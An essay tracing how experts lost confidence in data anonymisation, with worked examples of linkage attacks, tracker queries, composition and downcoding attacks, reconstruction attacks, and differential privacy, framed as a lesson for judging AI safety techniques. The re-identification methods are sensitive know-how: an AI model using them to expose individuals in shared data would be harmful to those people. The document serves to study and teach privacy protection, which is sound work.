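# How Experts Lost Confidence in Anonymisation, and What That Suggests About AI Safety Techniques

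## What anonymisation is and why it was trusted

Anonymisation is the alteration of personal data so that nobody can identify the people in it. Hospitals, census offices, search engines and universities use it to keep or share records without exposing the people they describe. Most commonly, the data holder deletes names, social security numbers and similar fields, makes a few others less precise, and shares what remains. For decades, most people who handled such data thought this was enough. Between the late 1990s and about 2010, many computer scientists and lawyers changed their minds after researchers and reporters identified a state governor in hospital records, a widow in AOL's search logs and subscribers in Netflix's film ratings. Many health researchers, companies and lawmakers continued to rely on anonymisation.

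People who work on AI safety face a similar problem. They have to decide how much to trust techniques, such as training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, before anyone knows how those techniques will fail.

### A hospital table

The law professor Paul Ohm, in *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), explained the procedure with an invented hospital database of twelve patients, most of which he borrowed from a paper by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. Six of its rows read as follows (a ZIP code is an American postal code):

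| Name | Race | Birth date | Sex | ZIP code | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | Black | 23 Oct 1965 | Female | 02138 | Painful eye |
| Marion | Black | 24 Aug 1965 | Female | 02138 | Wheezing |
| Forest | White | 23 Oct 1964 | Male | 02138 | Short of breath |
| Hilary | White | 15 Mar 1965 | Female | 02139 | Hypertension |
| Philip | White | 13 Aug 1964 | Male | 02139 | Aching joints |
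| Jamie | White | 5 May 1964 | Male | 02139 | Fever |

The name is a *direct identifier*, a field that identifies a person on its own. The hospital deletes the column, a step called *suppression*. This does little harm to research, though nobody outside the hospital can then contact Kate for a follow-up or match her record with one from another clinic.

Patients can still be identified from the remaining fields. No two of them share a birth date, so anyone who knows Forest's birth date and that he went to this hospital can find his row and read his complaint. Birth date is a *quasi-identifier*, a field that does not name anyone alone but may do so in combination with others, as birth date, sex and postal code do together. The attacker's knowledge of Forest's birth date is *auxiliary information*, meaning anything an attacker already knows or can look up about a person from outside the released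 data. Such information is often easy to find. Ohm cites an estimate that at least 10 million Americans showed their birthdays on social networks, or enough for a reader to work them out. *Re-identification* is linking a record back to a particular person, and a *linkage attack* does this by matching shared fields against a source that includes names.

The hospital could suppress birth date, sex and ZIP code as well. An attacker who knew everything else about Forest would then learn only that he had one of the four complaints listed for white patients. But a researcher could do almost nothing with the table except count complaints by race. Hospitals therefore often prefer *generalisation*, the replacement of an exact value by a coarser one. With birth dates cut to the year and ZIP codes to three digits, the table looks like this:

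| Race | Birth year | Sex | ZIP code | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | Female | 021xx | Painful eye |
| Black | 1965 | Female | 021xx | Wheezing |
| White | 1964 | Male | 021xx | Short of breath |
| White | 1965 | Female | 021xx | Hypertension |
| White | 1964 | Male | 021xx | Aching joints |
| White | 1964 | Male | 021xx | Fever |

A researcher can again study complaints by age and sex, but can no longer compare neighbourhoods 02138 and 02139 or answer questions that depend on age in months, which would rule out most work on infants. Forest's details are now the same as Philip's and Jamie's, so a neighbour who knows them is left with three possible complaints. Hilary is no better protected than before. She is the only white woman born in 1965, both in these six rows and in Ohm's full twelve, so anyone who knows that she is in the table can learn that she has hypertension.

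Statistical offices often publish totals instead of individual records, such as the number of men who complained of shortness of breath (two, in Ohm's full table). Nobody could tell that Forest is one of the two without a good deal of other information. Ohm mainly criticised a practice he called release-and-forget, in which a data holder releases individual rows and then makes no attempt to track what happens to them. A hospital that does this cannot take the table back when more auxiliary information turns up.

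The safety of the generalised table depends on what its reader already knows. A stranger who doesn't know whether Hilary was ever a patient learns nothing about her, while a colleague who drove her to the hospital learns her diagnosis. Security researchers record such assumptions in a *threat model*, which states what an attacker knows, wants and can do. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, argued in his textbook chapter *Inference Control* (2020) that nobody can evaluate statistical protection without one. In the mid-1990s a company called Source Informatics collected prescription data from British pharmacies to show drug makers how well their sales staff were doing. It removed the patients' names and replaced the doctors' names with letters, in groups of four or five practices. Anderson, who evaluated the system for the British Medical Association, realised that a sales representative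 who knew which doctor had gone skiing in the third week of January could identify that doctor by the dip in prescriptions. Nobody would have found this flaw by checking each column for identifying information. The developers then switched from counts to percentages, dropped some doctors at random and shifted the figures by a few weeks. Anderson thought the result robust, because the database was simple and the questions put to it stayed the same.

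### Lower risk, or no risk

A hospital that has treated its table in this way might claim that it has lowered the risk of re-identification, or it might guarantee that no one can re-identify the patients. A single successful attack refutes the guarantee but not the claim of lower risk. A trial in which the attackers identify very few people supports the claim of lower risk, at least against attackers of that kind, but cannot establish the guarantee. The vocabulary made the two claims easy to confuse. Ohm complained that most people take "anonymize" to mean achieving anonymity, when it ought to mean trying to achieve it. He wanted to replace the word with "scrub", since one can scrub a little or a lot.

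He used the term "robust anonymization assumption" for the prevailing belief that technologists could robustly protect people's privacy by making small changes to their data. He judged it "not fundamentally incorrect, but deeply flawed", and collected statements from people who held it, some more strongly than others.

Google came closest to guaranteeing anonymity. Its announcement, *Taking steps to further improve our privacy practices* (Fleischer and Wong, 2007), said it would anonymise its search logs after 18 to 24 months. The same sentence promised data that would be "much more anonymous" and that "can no longer be identified with individual users", but Google's method supported only the first, weaker claim. According to The Register (2008), Google had in mind "changing some of the bits" of each stored IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet), which would make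 a link to a particular user "less likely". IP addresses at the time had four parts, and Google deleted the last. That part can take 256 values, so each shortened address still pointed to a group of at most 256 computers. According to Ohm, Microsoft and Yahoo deleted the whole address.

In *Another step to protect user privacy* (2008), Google admitted that the characteristics that make log data useful against fraud also create privacy risk. In a statement from the same month, quoted by Ohm, the company conceded that complete anonymisation was "difficult to guarantee" but said identification was "very unlikely". In *An Analysis of Google Logs Retention Policies* (2011), Toubiana and Nissenbaum argued that the treated logs might still contain quasi-identifiers and that nobody could judge their resistance to attack without an external audit.

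In Washington, anonymisation looked like a way to search private records for terrorists without prying into everyone's affairs. The defence secretary appointed a Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee (TAPAC) in 2003, during the row over a Pentagon data-mining programme called Total Information Awareness. In 2004 its members recommended, in a passage that Ohm quotes, that agencies anonymise data "whenever practicable". But they clearly knew that anonymisation could be undone, since they also recommended that agencies obtain a court order, except in emergencies, before re-identifying anonymised data about Americans (reproduced with Onley, 2004, *Pentagon Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee urges data mining framework*).

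The Markle Foundation's task force on national security took a similar line in *Creating a Trusted Network for Homeland Security* (2003). It thought analysts could look for links among data sets without seeing identities, using methods such as one-way hashing, which turns a name into a string of digits that is very hard to reverse. The same report warned that a document stripped of identifying details could still infringe someone's privacy "if the missing pieces of data can be discerned from other sources". Both groups had in mind analysts who would work under supervision and get the identities back once they had shown cause, so they relied on anonymisation less than a hospital does when it gives away a table of patient data.

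Legal scholars and writers on research ethics mostly hedged too. Rubinstein, Lee and Schwartz, in *Data Mining and Internet Profiling* (2008), described a consensus among policy experts that anonymising names, addresses and social security numbers was "essential", but they listed it alongside legal authorisation, access controls and rules built into the search software. A 2009 guide to research ethics by Shamoo and Resnik, which Ohm quotes, conceded that re-identification was "a remote possibility in some situations" but still recommended anonymising genetic data. The most absolute statement Ohm quotes is from Barbara Evans, a scholar of medical privacy, who wrote of data with identifiers "completely and irrevocably removed", so that "future reidentification would be impossible". Ohm added in a footnote that Evans had told him she was reporting what regulators and others in bioethics commonly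 took anonymisation to mean, not her own opinion of what was feasible. This arguably makes her sentence better evidence, since it describes the usage of a whole field.

These documents show very wide reliance on anonymisation but rather less belief in its perfection than Ohm's phrase suggests. None of the passages he quotes quantifies the remaining risk or specifies the kind of attacker being considered.

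People had good reasons not to question anonymisation. It was cheap and simple, and it let data holders share data widely while promising privacy. Statisticians' professional ethics required it. Customers liked it, and personal-finance sites such as Mint promised to anonymise people's spending before publishing comparisons. Ohm argued that lawmakers used it to avoid weighing medical research or commercial innovation against privacy, because they believed anonymised data carried almost no risk.

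### The assumption in law

The United States wrote the assumption into its health privacy rules. Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a Privacy Rule under it, which took effect in 2003. The rule's term is "de-identification". Health information qualifies if it does not identify an individual and gives no reasonable basis for believing that anyone could use it to do so. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* names two ways of meeting the standard. Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge examines the data and formally concludes that it is not individually identifiable. Under Safe Harbor, the holder removes or coarsens eighteen kinds of identifier, most of which TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI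 According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* lists:

- names, places smaller than a state (the first three digits of a ZIP code may usually stay) and dates more exact than the year
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device serial numbers, web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints, voiceprints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs
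- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The holder must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data. Once these conditions are met, HIPAA's protections no longer apply.

The drafters coarsened birth dates and ZIP codes because Sweeney had shown how much those fields revealed. But a fixed list implies that everything not on it is harmless, and Ohm noted that this one leaves in place the hospital's name, the diagnosis, the year of the visit and the patient's age. By his reading, the generalised hospital table above would qualify as de-identified. The hospital could then release it, including Hilary's row, unless it knew that someone could identify her. When Ohm wrote, HHS had not amended the list in almost a decade.

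According to JD Supra, a legal news service, HHS stated in its guidance that both methods leave some risk of identification even when applied properly. The law nevertheless exempted the data completely, as if there were no risk.

European lawmakers also exempted anonymised data from the law, using an open-ended test. Under the Data Protection Directive of 1995, data was personal if it could identify someone "directly or indirectly". Recital 26, in the directive's preamble, required an assessment of "all the means likely reasonably to be used" by the holder or any other person to identify them. Bloomberg Law's *The EU Article 29 Working Party's Opinion on Privacy and Anonymity* highlights a second phrase in the recital, which required that identification be "no longer possible". The recital therefore contained two standards, reasonable likelihood and impossibility, and the directive offered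 no method for meeting either.

America's HIPAA list stays fixed as auxiliary information accumulates, while the European test depends on what attackers can currently do, so under the European test the same table may be anonymous one year and personal data a few years later. Ohm disliked both outcomes, the first because it protects too little and the second because the law might end up covering all data. The Europeans kept their approach, and the EDPB (2026), the board of EU privacy regulators, still asks which means of identification are "reasonably likely to be used". Both systems draw a sharp legal line between identifiable and anonymous data, which specialists had described as a continuum. According to an HHS report on privacy in health research, large amounts of data fall somewhere between identifiable and truly anonymous.

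### Whose confidence

At least five groups had a claim to expertise, and they did not change their views together. Data holders were the companies and agencies with records to share. They employed people who understood the techniques, and they had the most to lose if regulators stopped accepting them. Anderson compared data holders to tobacco and oil firms that denied inconvenient science for decades. Ohm, by contrast, declined to blame anyone for trusting anonymisation, since the success of the attacks had surprised even computer scientists.

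Lawyers came to the question late. Ohm wrote in 2010 that regulators and legal scholars had paid little attention to the research. Health-data specialists had faced the question in the 1990s, when hospitals computerised their records and, in Anderson's account, administrators and medical researchers hoped that removing names and addresses would be enough. Some specialists never gave up the claim that anonymisation lowered the risk. The Technology Policy Institute's *Little Risk of Re-Identification through Health Data* (2011) summarises a paper in which Jane Yakowitz and Daniel Barth-Jones argued that properly anonymised health data pose little risk to patients. A few well-known re-identifications could not refute that position.

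Official statisticians had always done more than delete names. Anderson writes that up to the 1960s the US census released one record in a thousand on tape, without names or exact addresses, and that its staff added random noise and withheld extreme values so that a rich family in a small village would not show up in the village's average income. Computer scientists took up the subject in the late 1970s, largely because of the census, and soon found that the obvious safeguards were easy to get round. Anderson adds that many developers of later privacy systems did not know this work and repeated the mistakes of the 1960s.

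## Mathematical warnings, from query attacks to differential privacy

A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as how many patients have diabetes or how much the professors earn in total, while keeping the individual records hidden. This reveals less than publishing a table of the records, but during the 1970s computer scientists worked out how users could still get at them.

In a 1970 article in the magazine *Datamation*, Lance Hoffman and W. F. Miller described a simple method for learning about a person from counts of records. A user who already knows a few facts about someone asks how many records match all of them. If the answer is one, the user adds another characteristic, such as a diagnosis, and asks again. An answer of one means the person has the diagnosis, and zero means they don't.

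The obvious defence is to refuse any question that very few records match. In 1975 Jan Schlörer, of the University of Ulm, described a technique for retrieving complete personal records despite such restrictions. It worked on any system whose users could combine conditions with AND and with either OR or NOT.

### Finding Dodd's salary

Four years later, Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* how general the problem was. They set out to refute a belief they attributed to many users and designers, that individual records stay confidential as long as the system refuses to report on groups that are too small.

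Their example is an invented college with twelve members, seven men and five women. These are the women:

| Name | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25K |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15K |
| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22K |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3K |
| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25K |

The system refuses any question that matches fewer than two people. It must also refuse any question that matches more than ten. Otherwise a user could ask for the whole payroll ($194K), then for the payroll without female computer science professors ($179K), and subtract to find what those professors are paid ($15K).

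Suppose a user knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science, and wants to find out her salary. The system won't answer a question about female computer science professors, because there is only one. So the user asks how many women there are (five) and how many women are not computer science professors (four), which confirms that Dodd is the only woman who is. The user then asks for the total salary of each group. The five women earn $90K and the four earn $75K, so Dodd earns $15K. The system answers all of these questions because each is about four or five people.

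Denning and her co-authors used the name *tracker* for a description, such as "women who are not computer science professors", that lets a user work out the answer to a forbidden question from the answers to permitted ones. This tracker works only for questions about Dodd, and the user had to know something about her to construct it. Their main result was that a single *general tracker* can be used to answer any forbidden question about the database.

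Let n be the number of records, and suppose the system answers questions only about groups of between k and n − k people. A general tracker is any description that matches at least 2k and at most n − 2k people. In the college, k is 2 and n is 12, so "male" qualifies because it matches seven people, which is between four and eight. The user asks for the total salary of everyone who is either male or a female computer science professor ($119K), then for the total of everyone who is either female or a female computer science professor ($90K). These add up to $209K, which counts Dodd twice and everyone else once. The user then adds the men's total to the women's to get the payroll of $194K, and subtracts it from $209K to get Dodd's salary, $15K. The same method works for any other forbidden group, since adding a group of fewer than k people to those who match the tracker, or to those who don't,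 always produces a group that the system will report on.

A general tracker can exist only if k is no more than a quarter of n. Below that limit, one always exists if the database contains at least 2k + 1 distinguishable kinds of people. A designer could set k higher, but a pair of trackers works up to a third of n. At that point the system refuses two thirds of all possible group sizes. Even beyond that, trackers for particular people usually exist. Trackers are also not hard to find. Schlörer had calculated that, if all the values in each category were equally common, more than 99% of the possible groups would often work as trackers, so a user could find one by guessing. He had also found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database.

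Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot both keep its records completely secret and give exact statistics for any group a user chooses. But a designer could still protect records by adding errors to the data or the answers, computing each answer from a random sample, or merging people into fixed blocks. Very large databases were also easier to protect than small ones.

Their theorem was about systems that answer questions, whereas most of the later scandals involved files of individual rows. The paper still gave readers good reason to worry about such files, because a hospital that publishes its rows without names has in effect answered every possible question about them in advance, including those about a single patient. The user who found Dodd's salary never used her name, and asked only about people with her sex, department and position.

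By 1983, four years after the tracker paper, specialists were more hopeful. Denning, who had co-written that paper, and Schlörer recalled in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that until the late 1970s every control anyone could think of had seemed easy to get round, too restrictive or too hard to compute. They now thought some controls might keep both the risk and the loss of information acceptable at a reasonable cost. One of these blocked any table whose cells held too few people on average. Data from 27 databases suggested an identification risk of about 1% when the average cell held 17 people. But Denning and Schlörer warned that none of the simple table controls guaranteed the safety of the tables it let through.

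### k-anonymity and its successors

In the 1990s, as hospitals computerised their records, researchers turned to tables with one row per person. Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed k-anonymity in 1998, after Sweeney had found the Massachusetts governor's records in hospital data that contained no names. K-anonymity requires each record to have the same quasi-identifier values as at least k − 1 others. The generalised hospital table in the previous section fails even for k = 2, because Hilary's row matches no other. If the hospital deleted her row, the other five would pass.

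Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, gave an example with two invented hospitals in the same city. Both have coarsened their patients' ages, cut their ZIP codes to 130** and suppressed their nationality. Here each line describes a group of patients whose rows look the same apart from the diagnosis:

| Hospital | Age | Patients | Diagnoses |
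|---|---|---|---|
| First | Under 30 | 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (2) |
| First | 30 to 39 | 4 | Cancer (4) |
| First | 40 or over | 4 | Cancer, heart disease, viral infection (2) |
| Second | Under 35 | 6 | AIDS, flu, cancer (2), tuberculosis (2) |
| Second | 35 or over | 6 | Cancer (3), tuberculosis, viral infection (2) |

The first hospital's table is 4-anonymous and the second's is 6-anonymous. Yet anyone who knows that a 35-year-old man was a patient at the first hospital learns from its table that he has cancer, even though they can't tell which row is his, because everyone in his group has cancer.

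Researchers responded with *l-diversity*, which requires each group to contain a variety of sensitive values. In one version, the sum of −p log p over all the diagnoses in a group must be at least log l, where p is each diagnosis's share of the group. In the first hospital's under-30 group, the shares are a quarter, a quarter and a half, which gives 1.04. That is between log 2 (0.69) and log 3 (1.10), so the group is 2-diverse but not 3-diverse. The cancer group scores zero, so it fails the test.

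A diverse group can still reveal a good deal about its members. One in twelve of the first hospital's patients has AIDS, but one in four of those under 30 does, so someone who learns that a patient is in the under-30 group should triple their estimate of the chance that the patient has AIDS. *t-closeness* limits what group membership reveals by requiring the mix of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table.

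None of the three rules accounts for information in other tables. Suppose Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and has been to both hospitals. Her group at the first hospital has three different diagnoses and her group at the second has four, but AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both.

Ganta and colleagues measured how often this would happen with two sets of census records, of about 30,000 and 70,000 people. From each they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, made each sample 5-anonymous separately, and treated occupation as the secret. Comparing the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the smaller set, which had 14 occupations, and about 60% in the larger, which had 247. An attacker could narrow the occupation to four possibilities for more than 60% of the shared people in the smaller set and about 95%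 in the larger. l-diversity and t-closeness reduced the leakage, but a considerable amount remained. Both also made the tables much coarser, so researchers could learn much less from them. In the larger set, with k at 10, the average group grew from 45 people to nearly 450 under l-diversity and nearly 1,300 under t-closeness.

The simulation assumed that the attacker knew who was in both samples and could find each person's group. Some anonymisation methods make finding the group harder, though on one of them a simple rule of thumb still found the right group about 70% of the time. Ganta and his co-authors were careful not to call their result a flaw in the schemes, since nobody had designed them for several independent releases. That is fair to the designers, but a hospital can't control what a nearby hospital publishes later.

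It can also happen with real data. Ross Anderson had evaluated a British prescription system and thought it robust, but a competitor later brought out a similar product with different safeguards. By 2015, according to *Inference Control*, people had realised that a drug company with access to both could occasionally work out what particular doctors prescribed.

Even a single release can fail when sets of fields that were protected separately are combined. Harvard and MIT published the records of 476,532 students on their online course platform edX after making them 5-anonymous separately for each of 17 overlapping sets of quasi-identifiers. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, combined the sets and found that 33,925 students, or 7.1%, were unique. The figure fell to 9,125 after allowing for students who had left out their sex, age or education. The universities had never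 claimed to protect the combination, but they had conceded that each field in it might be public.

### An attack on the whole family

Critics of k-anonymity had mostly complained that nobody can know in advance which fields an attacker will be able to look up. A defender could reply that the data holder should treat every field as a quasi-identifier, to be safe. In that case l-diversity and t-closeness add nothing to k-anonymity, and the earlier attacks stop working. According to Cohen, the central tenet of the whole approach was that k-anonymity would then give meaningful protection, and nobody had examined that claim.

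His attack, *downcoding*, undoes the coarsening of a table without using outside information about the people in it. It applies to methods that are both *hierarchical* and *minimal*. Hierarchical methods replace values with coarser ones in a fixed order, such as from city to state to country. Minimal methods never coarsen a record more than the rule requires. Minimality preserves as much of the data as possible, but it also reveals information.

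Cohen's smallest example has four people and two fields, old and rich. One person is old and rich, one is old and not rich, and two are neither. To make the table 2-anonymous, the data holder hides the wealth of the two old people so that their rows look the same. But if both old people had been rich, or neither had, their rows would already have matched and a minimal method would have hidden nothing. An attacker can therefore infer that one is rich and the other is not, and reconstruct the original table, in which each old person is unique.

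Cohen proved that, for some kinds of data, this attack works on a large scale against every minimal hierarchical method. For one fairly natural kind, in which the records form clusters, the attacker almost always narrows down at least three eighths of the fields in a fixed proportion of the records. For a more contrived kind, the attacker can recover every field of every record with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The proof covers k-anonymity, l-diversity, t-closeness and more than a dozen variants.

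Cohen's theorem refutes the idea that the rule protects people by itself, whatever the data look like. It does not show that any particular hospital's table is vulnerable, because the attack requires that the attacker know roughly how the data are distributed, that the records have enough fields, and that the data have the right shape. Cohen did not try the attack on existing anonymisation software, and knew of no free package that guaranteed minimality.

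### Reading a run of repairs

Even someone who couldn't understand the mathematics could have followed the sequence of events. Researchers proposed a rule for what made a table safe. Others found tables that met the rule but still exposed people, and then someone added a condition to exclude tables of that kind.

Repairs like these can still make progress. l-diversity rules out the cancer group, and it leaked less than plain k-anonymity in the census experiments. A series of repairs also doesn't prove that the next one will fail.

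It does weaken one kind of evidence for a new rule, that nobody has broken it, because every earlier rule was also unbroken when it was new. The rules all described the form of the published table, and none limited what a reader might infer from it. Anderson criticised k-anonymity for this in *Inference Control*, calling it a definition of a mechanism and not of a privacy property. Such a rule can exclude the attacks its designers have thought of, but it gives no grounds for confidence about others.

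So it would have been more informative to ask whether the designers could say which attackers their rule would stop. Ganta and colleagues describe two schemes whose designers tried to answer this by measuring how complex an attacker's outside knowledge was and proving that the scheme would withstand anything below a certain level. As outside knowledge, a second hospital's release was far above that level, because its complexity grows with the size of the data. But readers could at least see from the proof where the protection stopped.

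The repairs may also have drawn attention away from k-anonymity's underlying tenet. Each one started from k-anonymity and addressed a peripheral problem. By Cohen's account, nobody challenged the tenet itself until his own attack, more than twenty years after Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity.

### How much noise is enough

Denning and her co-authors had suggested adding errors to the answers. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how large those errors had to be for a very simple database.

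The database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as 1 for those with HIV and 0 for the rest. A user can ask how many people in any chosen group have a 1, and the system returns the true count plus some random noise. In a *reconstruction attack*, an attacker succeeds by using these answers to recover nearly all the bits.

Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* gives a short proof of the basic result. Suppose the noise never exceeds some number E, and the attacker has asked about every possible group. The attacker then checks every possible database, meaning every string of n zeros and ones, and rules out any whose count for some group differs from the system's answer by more than E. The true database is never ruled out, so at least one candidate remains. The attacker picks any remaining candidate.

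The survivor has the wrong bit for at most 4E people. For the group whose true bit is 0, the true count is zero, so the system's answer was at most E. The survivor's count for this group is within E of that answer, so it is at most 2E, and each person it counts is an error. By the same argument, the survivor makes at most 2E errors among the people whose true bit is 1. In a database of 10,000 people with noise of up to 24, the attacker therefore gets at least 9,904 of them right.

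Nobody could carry out this version, because 10,000 people can form 2^10,000 groups. But Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that a computer can run in reasonable time. It recovers nearly the whole database from roughly n(log n)² questions about randomly chosen groups, if the noise is well below the square root of n.

The square root arises because errors usually cancel only partly. If a candidate database is wrong about m people, some of its mistakes raise the count for a random group and others lower it, and the count typically misses the truth by about half the square root of m or more. If m is a fixed percentage of n, the error is of the order of √n. Noise much smaller than that can't hide it, so each random question has a fair chance of exposing a bad candidate, and enough questions will expose them all. The attacker can avoid checking candidates one by one by using a standard program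 to look for values between 0 and 1 that fit all the answers at once, then rounding each value to the nearer whole number.

This was bad news for statisticians, because √n is also about the size of ordinary sampling error. If half of a large population has some trait, the number who have it in a random sample of 10,000 will typically differ from 5,000 by about 50. Statisticians would like the noise added for privacy to be much smaller than this error, but the theorem shows that such small noise cannot protect people from a user who asks enough questions. Dwork reports that later researchers strengthened the result. In one version, the attack needs only about as many questions as there are people, and it still works when more than a fifth of the answers are wildly wrong.

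The same limit applies to published tables. Statisticians often asked Dwork and her colleagues for a "noisy table" that would give very accurate answers to any questions they thought of later. No such table can be safe, because an attacker can run the same queries on the table that they would have run on the system.

The result depends on how many questions the system answers. If it answers far fewer than there are people in the database, noise below √n can be enough to protect privacy. Agencies' published statistics answer a limited set of questions that no attacker has chosen, so in 2003 it was unclear whether the attack mattered for them. The privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines recalls in *Research highlights* that people outside academia largely ignored the theorem for this reason, until the US Census Bureau tried a reconstruction attack on its own data.

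### Differential privacy

The theorem raised the question of what a system would have to achieve to count as private. The statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed in 1977 that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork explains with an example why no useful database can meet this standard. Suppose Alan Turing regards his height as a secret, and someone knows only that he is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that reveals that average gives away Turing's height, even if he isn't in it.

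Since the harm occurs whether or not Turing takes part, leaving him out of the database would not help him. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a standard, *differential privacy*, that concerns only the additional risk a person runs by taking part. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except that one of them has an extra person's row. Let K be the procedure that produces the published output, including its random noise. K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

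Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

In words, adding or removing one person's data cannot make any outcome more than e^ε times as likely. With ε at 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so a result that has a 10% chance without your data has at most about an 11% chance with it. This limit holds whatever the attacker knows, so the definition doesn't have to mention quasi-identifiers or auxiliary information.

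A survey technique from the 1960s called *randomised response* shows how the numbers work. The interviewer asks a sensitive yes-or-no question, such as whether you have ever evaded tax, and you toss a coin in private. If it comes up tails, you answer truthfully. If it comes up heads, you toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A tax evader then says yes with probability 3/4, half from answering truthfully and a quarter from the second toss. Someone who has never evaded tax says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so the procedure is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. (The two databases here differ in one person's answer, a variant of the definition for cases in which everyone knows who took part.)

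The researcher can still estimate how common tax evasion is. If 400 out of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second toss. The other 150 came from the half of the sample who answered truthfully, so about 300 of the 1,000 have evaded tax. An individual's answer reveals much less. If you thought there was a 10% chance that your neighbour had evaded tax, learning that she answered yes should raise your estimate to 25%. If that increase is too large, the researcher can use coins that produce random answers more often.

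If the people in a survey trust the researcher with their true answers, the researcher can get much better accuracy for the same ε. One person can change a count by at most one, so the researcher need only add noise of the order of 1/ε to the total. With ε at ln 3, the typical error is about 1.3 people, however many took part, whereas the error of randomised response grows with √n. This is consistent with Dinur and Nissim's result, because the small error applies to a single question. Each further question weakens the protection, so to keep the overall ε fixed, the researcher must add more noise to every answer as the number of questions grows. An attacker who asks enough questions to attempt a reconstruction therefore gets answers too inaccurate for it to work.

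Differential privacy also limits the risk from the kind of comparison that exposed Alice. If two hospitals each publish differentially private statistics, the combined risk to her is at most the sum of the two values of ε. Ganta and colleagues proved that two looser versions of the definition also protect patients, whatever outside information an attacker has. A hospital can therefore work out how much its release adds to a patient's risk without knowing what anyone else has published.

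The definition leaves a good deal unprotected:

- It doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about you from facts about the population, as Turing's height shows. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows you smoke can charge you more whether or not you were in the study.
- It gives large groups little protection. For a group of g people the factor becomes e^(gε). With ε at 0.1, that is about 1.6 for a family of five and about 148 for a village of fifty.
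- It doesn't tell anyone which ε to choose. Dwork calls this a social question and tends to think of values between 0.01 and ln 3. A company could pick 1,000 and still call its product differentially private, though according to *Inference Control* this would basically amount to publishing the raw data.
- In its usual form it covers only what the data holder publishes. The original records still exist, and a thief or a court order may get at them.

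Differential privacy also changes what researchers receive. As Cohen points out, users and lay people like k-anonymised tables because each row corresponds to a real person, and differentially private data lack that correspondence. Anyone used to working with patient records, even coarse ones, had to give it up to get a guarantee against attacks that most of them had never seen.

### How far the warnings travelled

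In *Inference Control* Anderson wrote that by the time Ohm's article appeared, computer scientists had known for thirty years that anonymisation doesn't really work, while law and policy people had "stopped their ears". The dates partly support him, since the tracker theorem was thirty years old by then. But Ohm reported that the re-identifications of the 2000s had surprised computer scientists too. Their surprise is easier to understand given that the mathematical work of the 1970s was about systems that answer questions, and that by 1983 two of its leading authors were cautiously optimistic. Dwork wrote that even after the governor's case, people took several years to appreciate fully how much auxiliary information mattered.

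The early work also seems to have become little known. Anderson complains that developers of later privacy systems were often unaware of it, but this is one expert's impression and he gives no count. *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography* (Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang, 2022), a reading list for a privacy course, is a small sign of the same thing in teaching. It has long sections on re-identification and reconstruction. Its list of re-identification attacks goes back to Sweeney in 1997 and its list of reconstruction attacks to Dinur and Nissim in 2003, and neither list includes trackers. This is weak evidence, because course lists favour recent papers in any subject. Theorists had also not forgotten the early work, since Dwork begins her survey of failed defences with the subtraction trick, which she calls well known.

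Anderson gives the example of New Zealand's national database of medical records. Its designers encrypted the patients' names and had the system refuse any question that concerned fewer than six records, although Denning and her co-authors had shown in 1979 that this kind of rule was inadequate. The New Zealanders later recognised the weakness and let only a few medical statisticians with special clearance use the database.

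## Demonstrations on data that had been released

Hospital administrators could ignore a theorem about query systems more easily than they could ignore someone who had found a named patient in a file that a state was giving away. From 1997 onwards, researchers and reporters tried to identify people in data that agencies and companies had already released or routinely published, and five of these attempts became well known.

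### The governor's hospital records

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees, decided to give records of their hospital visits free to any researcher who asked. Its staff deleted names, addresses, social security numbers and other explicit identifiers. Sweeney recalls in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* that this was the best practice of the time. Nearly a hundred fields remained for each visit, including birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. According to Ohm, Governor William Weld assured the public that the deletions had protected patients' privacy.

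Sweeney, then a graduate student, heard about the plan in 1997 and did a sum in her head. There are 365 birthdays in a year, two sexes and about 78 years in a lifetime, which makes 365 × 2 × 78 = 56,940 combinations. The average ZIP code had only about 25,000 residents. With more than twice as many combinations as people, a large share of residents would have one to themselves. (If birth dates and sexes were spread evenly at random, the share would be about 64%.)

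Sweeney tested the idea on Weld, whose birth date and home address in Cambridge were public knowledge. For $20 she bought the city's voter list, which gave the name, address, birth date and sex of 54,805 people. Six of them had Weld's birth date, three of those were men, and only one of the men lived in his ZIP code. Only one person in the hospital file had that combination, too. Narayanan and Felten (2014) explain in *No silver bullet* that Sweeney then checked the record against publicly known facts about the governor. She sent his diagnoses and prescriptions to his office.

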